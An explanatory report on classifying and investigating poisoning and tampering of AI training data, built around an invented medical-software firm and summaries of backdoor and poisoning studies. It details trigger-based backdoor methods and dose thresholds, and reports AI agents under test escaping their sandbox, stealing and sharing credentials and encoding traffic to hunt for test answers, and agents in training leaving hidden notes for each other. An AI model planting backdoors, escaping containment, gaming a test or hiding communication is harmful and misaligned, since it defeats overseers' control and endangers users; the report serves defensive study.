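# Classifying and responding to poisoning and tampering of AI training data

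## What counts as an incident involving training data

The AI models behind chatbots and medical text tools are large sets of numbers, called weights. A computer adjusts these weights until the model reproduces patterns in a collection of examples, called the training corpus. The US National Security Agency, NSA (2025), in guidance written with agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, wrote that an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the decisions the model learns from it. An honest mistake in preparing the data can do similar damage.

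Loosely, an incident involving training data is any event that gives an organisation reason to doubt the data. Official definitions are narrower and differ on borderline cases. These differences matter because an event's classification often determines which team handles it and whether the organisation must report it to a regulator.

An invented case serves as the example throughout. A medical-software firm fine-tunes a language model on 2,000,000 documents. An engineer discovers that a storage key, a credential that lets its holder read and write the firm's files, has been exposed on the internet for nine days. Nobody at the firm knows whether a stranger used it.

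### How data becomes a model

Developers collect training data by buying it, taking it from their own records, or using a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Much of this data sits on computers that the developer does not control. Some public datasets, such as LAION-2B and COYO-700M, point to content on other people's web domains, so anyone who buys one of these domains after it expires controls what later downloaders receive from it. The NSA estimated that gaining enough control to poison a dataset effectively would cost roughly $1,000 in many instances and as little as $60 in some.

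Wikipedia publishes snapshots twice a month at known times, so someone can insert a false passage shortly before a snapshot, leaving other editors too little time to correct it. The NSA cited an analysis in which attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Ordinary crawled pages have no curator and no trusted earlier copy to compare them with.

Engineers then clean the data with scripts that strip out markup, drop duplicates, convert units and attach labels. The data is now in the organisation's own storage, where an employee, an intruder with write access or a bug can alter it. A bug here tends to affect many records at once, because a script applies the same rule to everything it reads.

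In the first large training run, a language model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text. The training program compares each prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Because the program reduces the average error over all examples, each example affects the weights a little, and one that appears ten times has about ten times the effect. Someone can still alter stored files between the last check and when the program reads them. NSA therefore advises developers to verify the database's certificate whenever a training run opens the database, and to abort the run if the check fails. The run produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at particular moments.

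Fine-tuning continues this procedure from a finished checkpoint, with a smaller and more specialised corpus. The medical-software firm works at this stage. Its model can pick up problems from the firm's own 2,000,000 documents or inherit them from whatever went into the model it started from. A firm needs a record of lineage (which data went into which model, and which models were built from it) to trace such problems.

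After releasing a model, developers often use users' ratings, corrections and conversations in the next round of training, so a user can change the training data without access to the storage system. NSA holds such feedback to the same security standards as the original corpus. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), also recommends tracking which user inputs enter which training set.

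### Corruption, tampering, poisoning and backdoors

Corruption is any unwanted change to training data, deliberate or accidental. Tampering is a type of corruption in which someone deliberately changes data that the organisation already holds, without authorisation. Data poisoning means planting or changing training examples to change the model's behaviour. It includes tampering done for that purpose, as well as planting material at a public source before a crawler collects it.

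Poisoning can create a backdoor, which is a behaviour that the model learns in training but shows only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Suppose someone adds documents to the firm's corpus that always place an unusual abbreviation before advice to skip a kidney test. The finished model might answer normally for months and give the bad advice only when a doctor types that abbreviation.

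Published guides define these terms differently. CoSAI classifies data poisoning as a data incident and a backdoor as a model incident. Because poisoning data is one way to create a backdoor, a team that follows these categories strictly could open two cases for one attack. CoSAI's category of "data integrity violations" covers the inputs to a running system, such as a self-driving car's sensor readings. This report uses "integrity compromise" to mean that data is no longer what its owner believes it to be, whether or not anyone broke in.

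Integrity is one of three properties by which security specialists describe damage to information. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, takes its definitions of them from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body:

- Confidentiality means keeping to the authorised limits on who may see information. The firm loses it if a stranger copies patient letters out of the corpus.
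- Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". The firm loses it if someone changes a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg in 200 documents.
- Availability means timely and reliable access to information. The firm loses it if an extortionist encrypts the corpus and the next training run cannot start.

One event can damage more than one of these. In CISA's example, a person who gets into a system with stolen credentials causes a loss of confidentiality, and also causes a loss of integrity if they then modify something. The exposed key could have permitted both. Unauthorised access does not by itself show that anything was altered, and the firm does not yet have the evidence to tell whether it was.

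### Changes that lie outside the training data

A model can start to behave badly even when its training corpus is sound. For example, someone with access to a checkpoint can edit the weights directly or replace the file. Every document in the corpus will still match its hash, a short value computed from a file that changes if the file does, so investigators who check only the data will find nothing wrong.

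The fault may also lie in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator sends to the model before each conversation. A change to the prompt takes effect immediately, and its effect ends when the operator corrects it. Many products also search a store of documents while answering and paste what they find into the model's input. A false document in that store misleads the model only when the search retrieves it, and deleting the document ends the effect.

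An altered document in a training dataset has no effect until a model trains on it. After that, its influence remains in the model's weights even if someone deletes the document. NIST's Vassilev also distinguishes attacks at training time, such as poisoning, from attacks on a model while it answers.

Running the same checkpoint without its system prompt or document store is a quick test that helps locate a fault. If the bad behaviour persists, its source is in the weights. If it stops, the prompt or the documents are the more likely source, but a document in the store may contain the trigger for a backdoor in the weights. If the firm uses its 2,000,000 documents both for fine-tuning and as a store to search, an attacker with one exposed key could cause the same behaviour through either fine-tuning or retrieval.

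A model's performance can decline even when nobody has changed the model or its training data, because the material that users submit has moved away from what the model saw in training. Engineers call this data drift. The NSA suggests that slow decline points towards drift and abrupt change towards an attack. That rule is reasonable for crude sabotage but not for backdoors, which are designed to leave ordinary performance unchanged. A bug can also cause an abrupt change.

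### The JCDC definition, tested on three cases

In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose dividing AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and cases of misuse or malfunction, where the use or failure of an AI system causes harm. For attacks, they adopt a working definition from the playbook of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which CISA and private companies plan cyber defence together. Under this definition, an event is an AI cybersecurity incident if it "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of another system that the AI system enables or creates, or of information held on any of these systems. Its core wording follows the general definition of an incident in the U.S. Code (2024), which does not mention AI. Raunak and Cihon's examples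 include data poisoning and the compromise of datasets in the supply chain.

The phrase "without lawful authority" is easy to apply to an attempted change that failed, but it is unclear whether it covers a faulty script that duplicated records or a false web page that a crawler collected.

In the failed attempt on the fourth day, a stranger used the exposed key to try to overwrite 300 of the firm's files, but the storage service refused because the firm had locked them. The stranger plainly had no authority, so whether the attempt counts as an incident depends on the word "imminently" in the definition. The firm should count it as one because, while the key still worked, the stranger could have turned to files without a lock. An attempt with a key that the firm had cancelled months earlier would be much harder to fit under the definition. The law on reporting is narrower. Congress excluded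 danger that is imminent but not actual from the term "cyber incident" in the U.S. Code, so the response team may be handling an incident that the regulator doesn't count as one.

A faulty cleaning script at the firm writes 20,000 of the documents ten times each. Their share of the corpus rises from 1% to about 9% (200,000 of 2,180,000 entries), which increases their influence on the model's weights. NSA warns that unintended duplicates can skew a model and cause overfitting, in which the model fits particular examples too closely and performs worse on new ones. The corpus's integrity has suffered because its contents are no longer what the firm believes them to be.

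The engineer had permission to run the script but not to spoil the data, so whether this is an incident under the JCDC wording depends on what "without lawful authority" means. It is not an incident if authority concerns who may act on the system, but it is if authority concerns the result. CISA leaned towards the narrower reading in the reporting rule it proposed in April 2024. Under that rule, an organisation that knows the cause for certain need report only if someone acted without lawful authority. An organisation that does not know the cause must report a sufficiently serious event if it reasonably believes that someone may have done so. CISA also excluded accidents by contractors acting in good faith at the owner's request, such as a service provider misconfiguring a device. On this approach, duplicated records can count as an incident at first and stop counting as one when somebody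 finds the bug that caused them.

*3004.470-2 Definitions*, part of the US federal contracting rules, also includes violations of security policies and procedures, so an engineer running a script without a required security review would count, regardless of the engineer's authority. Raunak and Cihon's categories, however, leave out some events that need repair. If the firm catches the duplicates before training, the event fits neither category because there is no adversary and no harm from an AI system.

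Accidents deserve this attention because they are common. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a slide deck from the US investment organisation In-Q-Tel, reports that 95% of 169 AI incidents in a 2021 analysis involved no attacker. Those incidents covered AI failures of every sort and came from public media reports, which are unlikely to include poisoning that nobody noticed. The figure is a good reason to consider a bug early, but it is weak evidence of what happened to a corpus whose key was exposed for nine days.

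The false web page is the hardest case to fit into the definition. Someone might publish a page with an invented drug interaction on their own site, hoping that AI developers will collect it. When the firm's crawler collects the page, nobody has broken into anything, and the stored copy matches the original exactly. In many places it is lawful to publish a false statement on one's own site or to buy an expired domain. The page counts as data poisoning if its author meant to influence a model, and as bad source material if the author was merely wrong.

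Raunak and Cihon's examples suggest that they would want the definition to include the deliberate version. The wording does not ensure this, because it is unclear which part lacked authority: the page's publication, its hidden purpose, or its inclusion in a corpus whose owner would have refused it. A statute or a website's terms might settle this in a particular country. A response team cannot wait for that, and would do better to open a case whenever it has reason to doubt the integrity of its data and leave the question of authority to the lawyers.

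### The order of the work

Responders should preserve the evidence, classify the event, check the data and the model, provisionally grade the severity, contain the damage, repair, and report, in that order. Preservation comes first because later steps can destroy evidence. CoSAI calls for forensic copies before containment, so the firm should save the storage logs and the corpus in its present state before anyone restores a backup. The steps overlap, and containment starts well before the investigation is finished. Cancelling the exposed key need not destroy any evidence, so the firm should do it at once. Brennen points out that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and recommends writing a short-term containment plan for every system before it is deployed. Legal deadlines can also start before the facts are complete. Under the US law on incidents in critical infrastructure,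 covered organisations would generally have 72 hours to report a substantial incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred, although the final rule was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The firm may therefore have to withdraw its model, and perhaps notify an authority, before it knows whether anyone altered the data.

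## How much altered data it takes to change a model

With nine days and a working key, a stranger could have altered a few hundred of the firm's 2,000,000 documents. That is often enough to create a backdoor, though so few altered documents would usually do little damage to a model's general quality. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 planted documents created a backdoor in models of very different sizes, even though the largest learned from over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The researchers work at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

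### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (also called weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes at half and double that ratio. Each corpus had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random positions. Training every combination three times produced 72 models.

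Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 tokens picked at random. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

The researchers measured success with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i* | earlier tokens) )

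Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability given to each one. A model that chooses evenly among 50 tokens at every step has a perplexity of 50. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, it worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is about one token in 620,000, or 0.00016%, of the largest corpus, which had 260 billion tokens. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model, a share about 22 times larger, but the results were much the same.

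A likely reason is that the clean documents do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it. In another test, on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The researchers varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

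These numbers count documents that reach the final corpus, and getting them there is harder for someone without access to the firm's systems. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that an attempt to plant a comment on a crawled web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training corpus, because many pages take no comments and filters discard much of the rest. At that rate, planting 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts, whereas anyone with the firm's storage key could add 250 files directly.

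### The fine-tuning experiments

Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which is what the medical-software firm does. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which a poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. They also used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German when triggered. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

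For Llama, they fitted a formula in which n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Solving the formula for 80% success gives about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Extrapolating to the firm's 2,000,000 documents gives about 35. This figure is only suggestive, because the firm's set is twenty times the size of the largest one tested and the researchers caution that many other formulas would fit their data. The number needed also depends on the learning rate, a training setting that controls how far each example moves the weights. In a set of 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest.

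The main result, 250 documents, may not hold for other attacks or larger models. The attack tested made models produce gibberish, a crude behaviour chosen partly because it is easy to measure during training. An attacker would usually want something more useful. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's largest models.

### Harder behaviours take more

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried something more ambitious, which was to make an agent, a model that operates a computer, issue an attacker's command when it met the trigger. Their corpus held 100 billion tokens, and their largest model had 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 planted documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, that model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of triggered prompts. This result comes from a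 single training run.

When planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus, or about 500,000 documents, the rate averaged 10.5%. It reached 92.7% with a different trigger, a kind of file path that occurs in ordinary requests. The wording mattered as much as the amount. With the same file-path trigger and the same 0.1% share, the rate was only 3.2% when the documents conveyed the rule in another way.

Fine-tuning studies from 2026 also report different thresholds. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, testing a backdoor that makes an agent call a software tool without the user's knowledge. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half the data, and installation became common from about 1,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports reliable backdoors from 23 poisoned examples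 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 15 or fewer in a 7-billion-parameter one, though both figures come from one dataset and a short training run. I expect the threshold for any new behaviour to be hard to predict.

### When the percentage matters

The number of poisoned examples usually matters more than their share of the data, but there are exceptions. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoning that makes a model mention a chosen entity in its answers. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones had the same effect as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, so doubling the number while keeping the share at 40% added nothing. The type of prompt also mattered. With 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended prompts, the model mentioned the entity more than half the time, but with the same number of answers to moderately open-ended prompts, it did so less than 20% of the time.

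Adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another model's traits from such output when both start from the same weights. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the copy answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if the name Michael appeared, and none if it did not.

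Longer training does not explain this, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for just as many steps still produced no German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help by separating the task (continuing a series of numbers) from the trigger (the name Michael). The two always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training can tie the German trait to the task, and the trait then does not appear when someone asks for a short story. The clean lists contain the task without the name or the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation for the German.

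With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all were poisoned. The same pattern appeared in a simple image classifier and in models trained on old-fashioned bird names. But a different model, given 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, did learn the trait in at least one run. Poisoning also required a minimum number of poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data.

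This may help reconcile the findings. In the Llama experiments by Souly and colleagues, every poisoned example had a clean counterpart in which the model refused a harmful question that lacked the trigger. The training data therefore always contained this contrast, and adding more clean data changed little.

Graf and colleagues' results also fit better with an effect that depends on the amount of planted text than with one that depends on its share of the corpus. They planted text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter. In the smallest model, a 0.01% share, or about 260,000 tokens, shifted the model's preference by 9.5 percentage points. In the largest, a 0.001% share, or about 520,000 tokens, shifted it by 11.2 points. The share was ten times smaller in the largest model, but the amount of planted text was about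 double and the effect was similar. The comparison is only rough because model size also differed.

### Later training can weaken what was planted

Most developers train a model further after its first large run, which can weaken a planted behaviour. Graf and colleagues gave their models clean instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests. In the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, the shift at the highest dose fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept under 15%.

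Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern. After each of three further stages of clean training, the file-path trigger's success rate on their 4-billion-parameter agent was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7%. Smaller models ended much lower, at 51.9% and 13.1%. Differences between the planted behaviours could explain the opposite results. Instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including questions about aircraft makers, but it may not affect a behaviour that appears only with a trigger.

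Souly and colleagues weakened triggered backdoors in two models. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But those examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, so a team that does not know what an attacker planted cannot write them. Ordinary clean fine-tuning also brought the Llama backdoor's success rate close to zero when up to 100,000 clean examples followed the poisoned ones.

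None of this helps the medical-software firm much by default. Its own fine-tuning is the last training before release, so no later stage would weaken the effect of anything planted in its 2,000,000 documents. Deliberately removing that effect is part of the repair work.

### Medical misinformation

An attacker does not need a trigger. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues planted false medical claims in a copy of the Pile, a popular public dataset for training language models. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of the study, concludes that even a small amount of such material can produce a model that endangers patients.

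The smallest amount of altered data was 0.001% of the training data. With that amount, harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. The technology news site TechSpot reported that over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. These figures do not contradict each other, because the first is an increase and the second is a share of all answers.

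According to the review, the poisoning did not change scores on ordinary language benchmarks. NYU Langone, the medical centre that announced the research, reported that popular open-source benchmarks for medical models could not detect it either. Its announcement names GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 as models that received the false claims, but in the passage TechSpot quotes, the researchers discuss LLaMA 2 as a hypothetical target. They say that poisoning its 2 trillion training tokens in the same way would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100.

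That estimate keeps the share fixed at 0.001%, which for LLaMA 2 means 20 million tokens, or 40,000 articles of 500 tokens each. If the number of documents matters more than their share, fewer articles might be enough. But the evidence that the number needed stays nearly constant as the corpus grows comes mainly from backdoors activated by a trigger. It may not apply to false claims about a vaccine, because the corpus also contains correct statements about the vaccine, whereas it contains nothing that contradicts what the model learns about a made-up trigger.

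### General damage and targeted change

General damage makes a model worse at most things, so ordinary tests reveal it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of harm by corrupting part of a training corpus and checking how well the model predicted clean text. They used larger doses than the backdoor studies, and found that the damage followed a power law:

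Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants fitted to the results, which change with model size and length of training. Cutting the share to a tenth would cut the damage to a tenth if a were 1, and to a hundredth if a were 2. The researchers proved that a should normally be 2 when the model's error varies smoothly with the share, but they measured values that were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare examples that carry a lot of information. Either way, the poisoned share is a useful guide to general damage, and a tiny share does little.

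A targeted change affects a model's behavior only for a particular subject, user or trigger. Ordinary tests are poor at finding it because they report an average. Suppose the firm tests its model on 1,000 medical questions, two of which concern the kidney test that an attacker wants doctors to skip. If the model goes from getting both right to getting both wrong, its score falls by 0.2 percentage points. For a model that scores around 80%, the random choice of questions alone typically shifts the score by about 1.3 points. If the bad advice also needs a trigger that appears in none of the questions, the score does not change.

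Poisoned models can score as well as clean ones on general benchmarks. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, against 58.3% for the clean model. Souly and colleagues found that fine-tuning a Llama model on clean data lowered its score on a set of easy science questions from 95% to 50%, while the poisoned version scored 75%. They suspect the poisoned version did better because its training set was more varied.

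Whether a targeted change is noticed can also depend on what the altered model is compared with. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, fine-tuned two models to sort security alerts into harmless and malicious. They added 100 malicious alerts from a user named Alice, mislabelled as harmless, to 1,000 ordinary alerts. Both poisoned models then dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in the test set, while their overall accuracy was 82.7%. That was far above the untuned models' scores of about 18%, but below the 96% and 86% scored by models tuned on clean data. Most buyers of a fine-tuned model have no version tuned on clean data to compare it with. One of the clean models also dismissed 71% of Alice's malicious alerts, so the poison explains only part of the failure in the poisoned version of that model.

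### What the firm can infer from a percentage

Suppose the firm discovers that someone changed 200 documents, or 0.01% of its corpus. A manager can't decide whether to delay a release from that percentage alone, because the effect also depends on what was changed. If all 200 documents pair the same odd abbreviation with the same bad advice, that is more than it took to plant a backdoor in several fine-tuning experiments. Two hundred unrelated spelling errors would probably have no noticeable effect. The duplicates from the faulty cleaning script made up about 9% of the entries, yet they might cause only a modest loss of quality that ordinary tests would catch.

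The firm should therefore record how many documents changed, what the changes have in common, and which models trained on them. It should also record the percentage of training data that changed, mainly as a guide to general damage. How these facts affect the severity grade is a separate decision.

Screening that removes 90% of 1,000 planted examples still leaves 100, which was enough to poison GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training a small test model on the suspect documents alone could wrongly clear them, because Clarke and colleagues' poisoned lists had no visible effect until the training data also included clean lists. For the same reason, the firm should not dilute suspect documents by adding more clean ones of the same kind.

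## Telling unauthorised access from altered data

The medical-software firm has to find out whether any documents were altered before it can count how many. Investigators need to treat unauthorised access and altered data as separate questions because each requires different evidence and a different repair.

### Six questions, from exposure to effect

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | What a "yes" leaves open |
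|---|---|---|
| Could an outsider reach the data? | Where the key appeared, what it opened, and when it stopped working | Whether anyone used it |
| Did an outsider read the data? | Storage logs, network records, files recovered from the intruder's machine | Whether the outsider could change anything |
| Could the outsider write? | The permissions of the key and of any other credential within the outsider's reach; locks on the files | Whether the outsider did write |
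| Did the outsider write? | Write logs, version history, comparison with a trusted earlier copy | Whether any model trained on the change |
| Did a training run use altered data? | The run's start time and its record of the files it read | Whether the change had any effect |
| Did the altered data change the model's behaviour? | Tests of the model, ideally beside one trained on clean data | How much harm followed |

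A "yes" to one question doesn't imply a "yes" to the next. Automated programs search the internet for exposed keys, and one might collect the firm's key without anyone using it. A thief who downloads the corpus may want only the patient letters and alter nothing. An altered file may sit in a folder that no training run reads, or the firm may restore it from a backup before the next run. Even if a model trains on 200 altered documents, its answers to doctors may stay the same.

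If the exposed key had no write permission, nobody used that key to change the corpus. But someone who can read files may find other keys in them, so investigators also have to check whether each credential the intruder could have read had write permission.

Investigators can also start with an altered document and work back to the cause. If a document no longer matches a hash that the firm stored securely, it has changed, even if the logs show no unauthorised access. The mismatch does not identify who or what changed the document, and the cause may be a faulty cleaning script.

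### What missing logs leave open

Storage services can log who opened or changed each file, but many do not record every read unless the owner turns this on. Owners also delete old logs to save money, and an intruder with enough access may delete recent ones. If the firm keeps its logs for seven days and discovers the key after nine, it has no record of the first two days. If the remaining logs show no writes, the firm can report "no recorded writes" for the last seven days and "unknown" for the first two.

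How far a search that finds nothing should reassure the firm depends on how likely it was to find a change. Let p be the probability, before the search, that someone altered the data. Let d be the probability that the search would detect an alteration if there were one. If the search finds nothing, and never flags clean data by mistake, the probability of an alteration becomes:

p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

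If the starting probability p is 10%, a search that finds nothing lowers it to about 1.1% if the search had a 90% chance of detecting an alteration, but only to about 7.7% if it had a 25% chance. With no logs and no other check, d is zero and the probability stays at 10%. In practice p is a judgement and d is hard to measure, so the formula is unreliable for exact figures, but it shows why it is important to ask what a search could have found before relying on its result.

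### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish and download models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently looking for the answers to the test. The campaign lasted from 9 to 13 July, and the agents spent about two and a half days of it inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and published a technical timeline on 27 July.

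The agents certainly read data. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) includes the timeline's summary, in which Hugging Face listed five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the test. The agents also read records of searches on Hugging Face's dataset server. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI added that its agents had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

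The agents gained write access as well. According to OpenAI, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, confirmed that their accounts had write access to the platform, and shared the credentials with other agents. The IT company noze reported in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) that the agents also gained write access to Hugging Face's own source code.

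Published accounts differ on how much of the infrastructure the agents controlled. OpenAI described administrator-level access to one connected cluster (a group of servers managed together) and a privileged foothold in another. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis of the timeline by a company that sells credential-management software, reports that the agents gained full control of two clusters within one second and reached most of the others with the same faulty permission. The extent of their access matters for integrity because investigators have to look for changes wherever the agents could have made them.

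The agents did write to the platform in one sense, since they published datasets of their own during the attack. They also opened a pull request, a proposal to change code, to test Hugging Face's build system. Whether they altered anything that other people relied on is a separate matter, and Hugging Face's findings vary by system:

| System | What the agents could do | What Hugging Face found |
|---|---|---|
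| Internal database of the dataset server | Read it with a stolen password | No writes in the audit log from the servers examined; no sign of bulk copying in network records |
| Main production database | Nothing: two connection attempts timed out | The agents never reached it |
| Source code | Write to it | No unauthorised commits (recorded changes), branches or workflow changes |
| Published container images and packages | Possibly change them through the source code | The files match their expected digests, another name for hashes |
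| Public models, datasets and Spaces (apps that users host on the site) | Write through at least 14 user accounts | No evidence of tampering |

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach (2026) gives a narrower version of the finding on source code, which is that no unauthorised change shipped to users. That is the important point for software customers, but an organisation that trains models would want the broader finding, because an altered cleaning script can damage a corpus even if the script is never released.

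Hugging Face also found signs of restraint. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an employee, Adrien Carreira, as saying that the agents had made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the action. Delinea noted that the permissions in force had in any case denied every request that would have changed something. Both findings concern the cloud service that hosts Hugging Face's servers. They don't cover the datasets, which users change through the platform itself.

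### "No evidence of tampering" and "verified clean"

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) makes two different claims. The company found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, but reported that its container images (ready-to-run copies of its software) and published packages were "verified clean".

To verify that something is clean, an investigator needs a record of its correct state. Hugging Face builds its own images and packages, so it can keep a list of their correct digests. A matching digest is strong evidence that a published file has not changed since the build, as long as the intruder could not also change the list. It does not show that the code was sound before the build, which is why the separate review of commits matters.

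Public datasets are much harder to verify in this way. Their owners constantly make legitimate changes, so Hugging Face has no single correct version of each to compare with. Anyone using the credentials of those 14 users could have made a change that looked like the owner's, and often only the owner can tell the difference. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and to review recent activity on their accounts, which would help owners spot such a change.

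The reliability of a finding of "no evidence of tampering" therefore depends on how thorough the search was. In the timeline's summary, Hugging Face went further and stated that no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages had been affected apart from the five datasets that the agents accessed. The checks that noze and Dubach describe cover the database, network records, source code, images and packages, but neither mentions comparing the public datasets with earlier copies.

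News reports can blur the difference between finding no evidence of tampering and verifying that something is clean. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) applied "hasn't seen evidence" of tampering to models, datasets, Spaces and the software supply chain, which understated the finding on images and packages. Calling everything "verified clean" would be a worse mistake for a developer about to train on a public dataset. Dubach recommends describing access, modification and publication in separate sentences.

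The reconstruction covers only the about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face could recover from the agents' logs and match with its own. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators later recovered by decoding the logged traffic, according to noze. A team that stopped after the first scan could have reported "no evidence" of many thefts that did happen.

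The period a review covers also matters. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents used exposed tokens belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository on the platform. A review of only 9 to 13 July would have missed this activity, although OpenAI has no evidence that it was connected to the intrusion.

After the timeline appeared, noze pointed out that no independent forensic investigation had confirmed it. OpenAI (2026) had brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to help check its understanding of what the models did on both companies' networks. That is useful, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI, one of the parties involved.

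The public evidence makes it unlikely that the agents altered a public dataset. They appear to have been looking for test answers, which gave them little reason to alter data. A developer who downloaded a dataset during those days could find out whether it was tampered with by comparing it with a copy from before 9 July and asking the owner about any differences.

### When nobody breaks in

Training data can lose its integrity while every access log looks normal, because the person responsible may be an employee or may never touch the organisation's systems.

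In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It denied reports that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said that its commercial models were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Interns on such projects usually need access to training systems, so checking the logs for unauthorised users would probably not have revealed the interference.

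In the ByteDance case, which people sometimes cite as data poisoning, the company described interference with training tasks but did not say that anyone had altered training data. The case is good evidence that insiders sabotage training, but it is little help in estimating how often they alter data.

OpenAI reported a less familiar example from its own training runs. In May 2026, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. They used shared credentials that the company had given them for fetching packages, and leaving the notes required no break-in. These agents learn from their own attempts at tasks, so material they find during an attempt can affect what they learn. The notes had changed the training environment without OpenAI's knowledge. Some agents that trained during this period built a new message board during the July tests, though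 the timing alone does not show that they learned to do so from the notes.

Poison Fountain, a campaign reported by the technology news site The Register in January 2026, tries to poison training data from outside developers' systems. Its anonymous organisers ask website owners to link to pages of computer code that looks sound but contains subtle errors, in the hope that AI crawlers will collect the code and that models trained on it will get worse. The stored copy would match its hash, as with any false page that a crawler collects, so a developer would have to check the code or where it came from to detect the poisoning.

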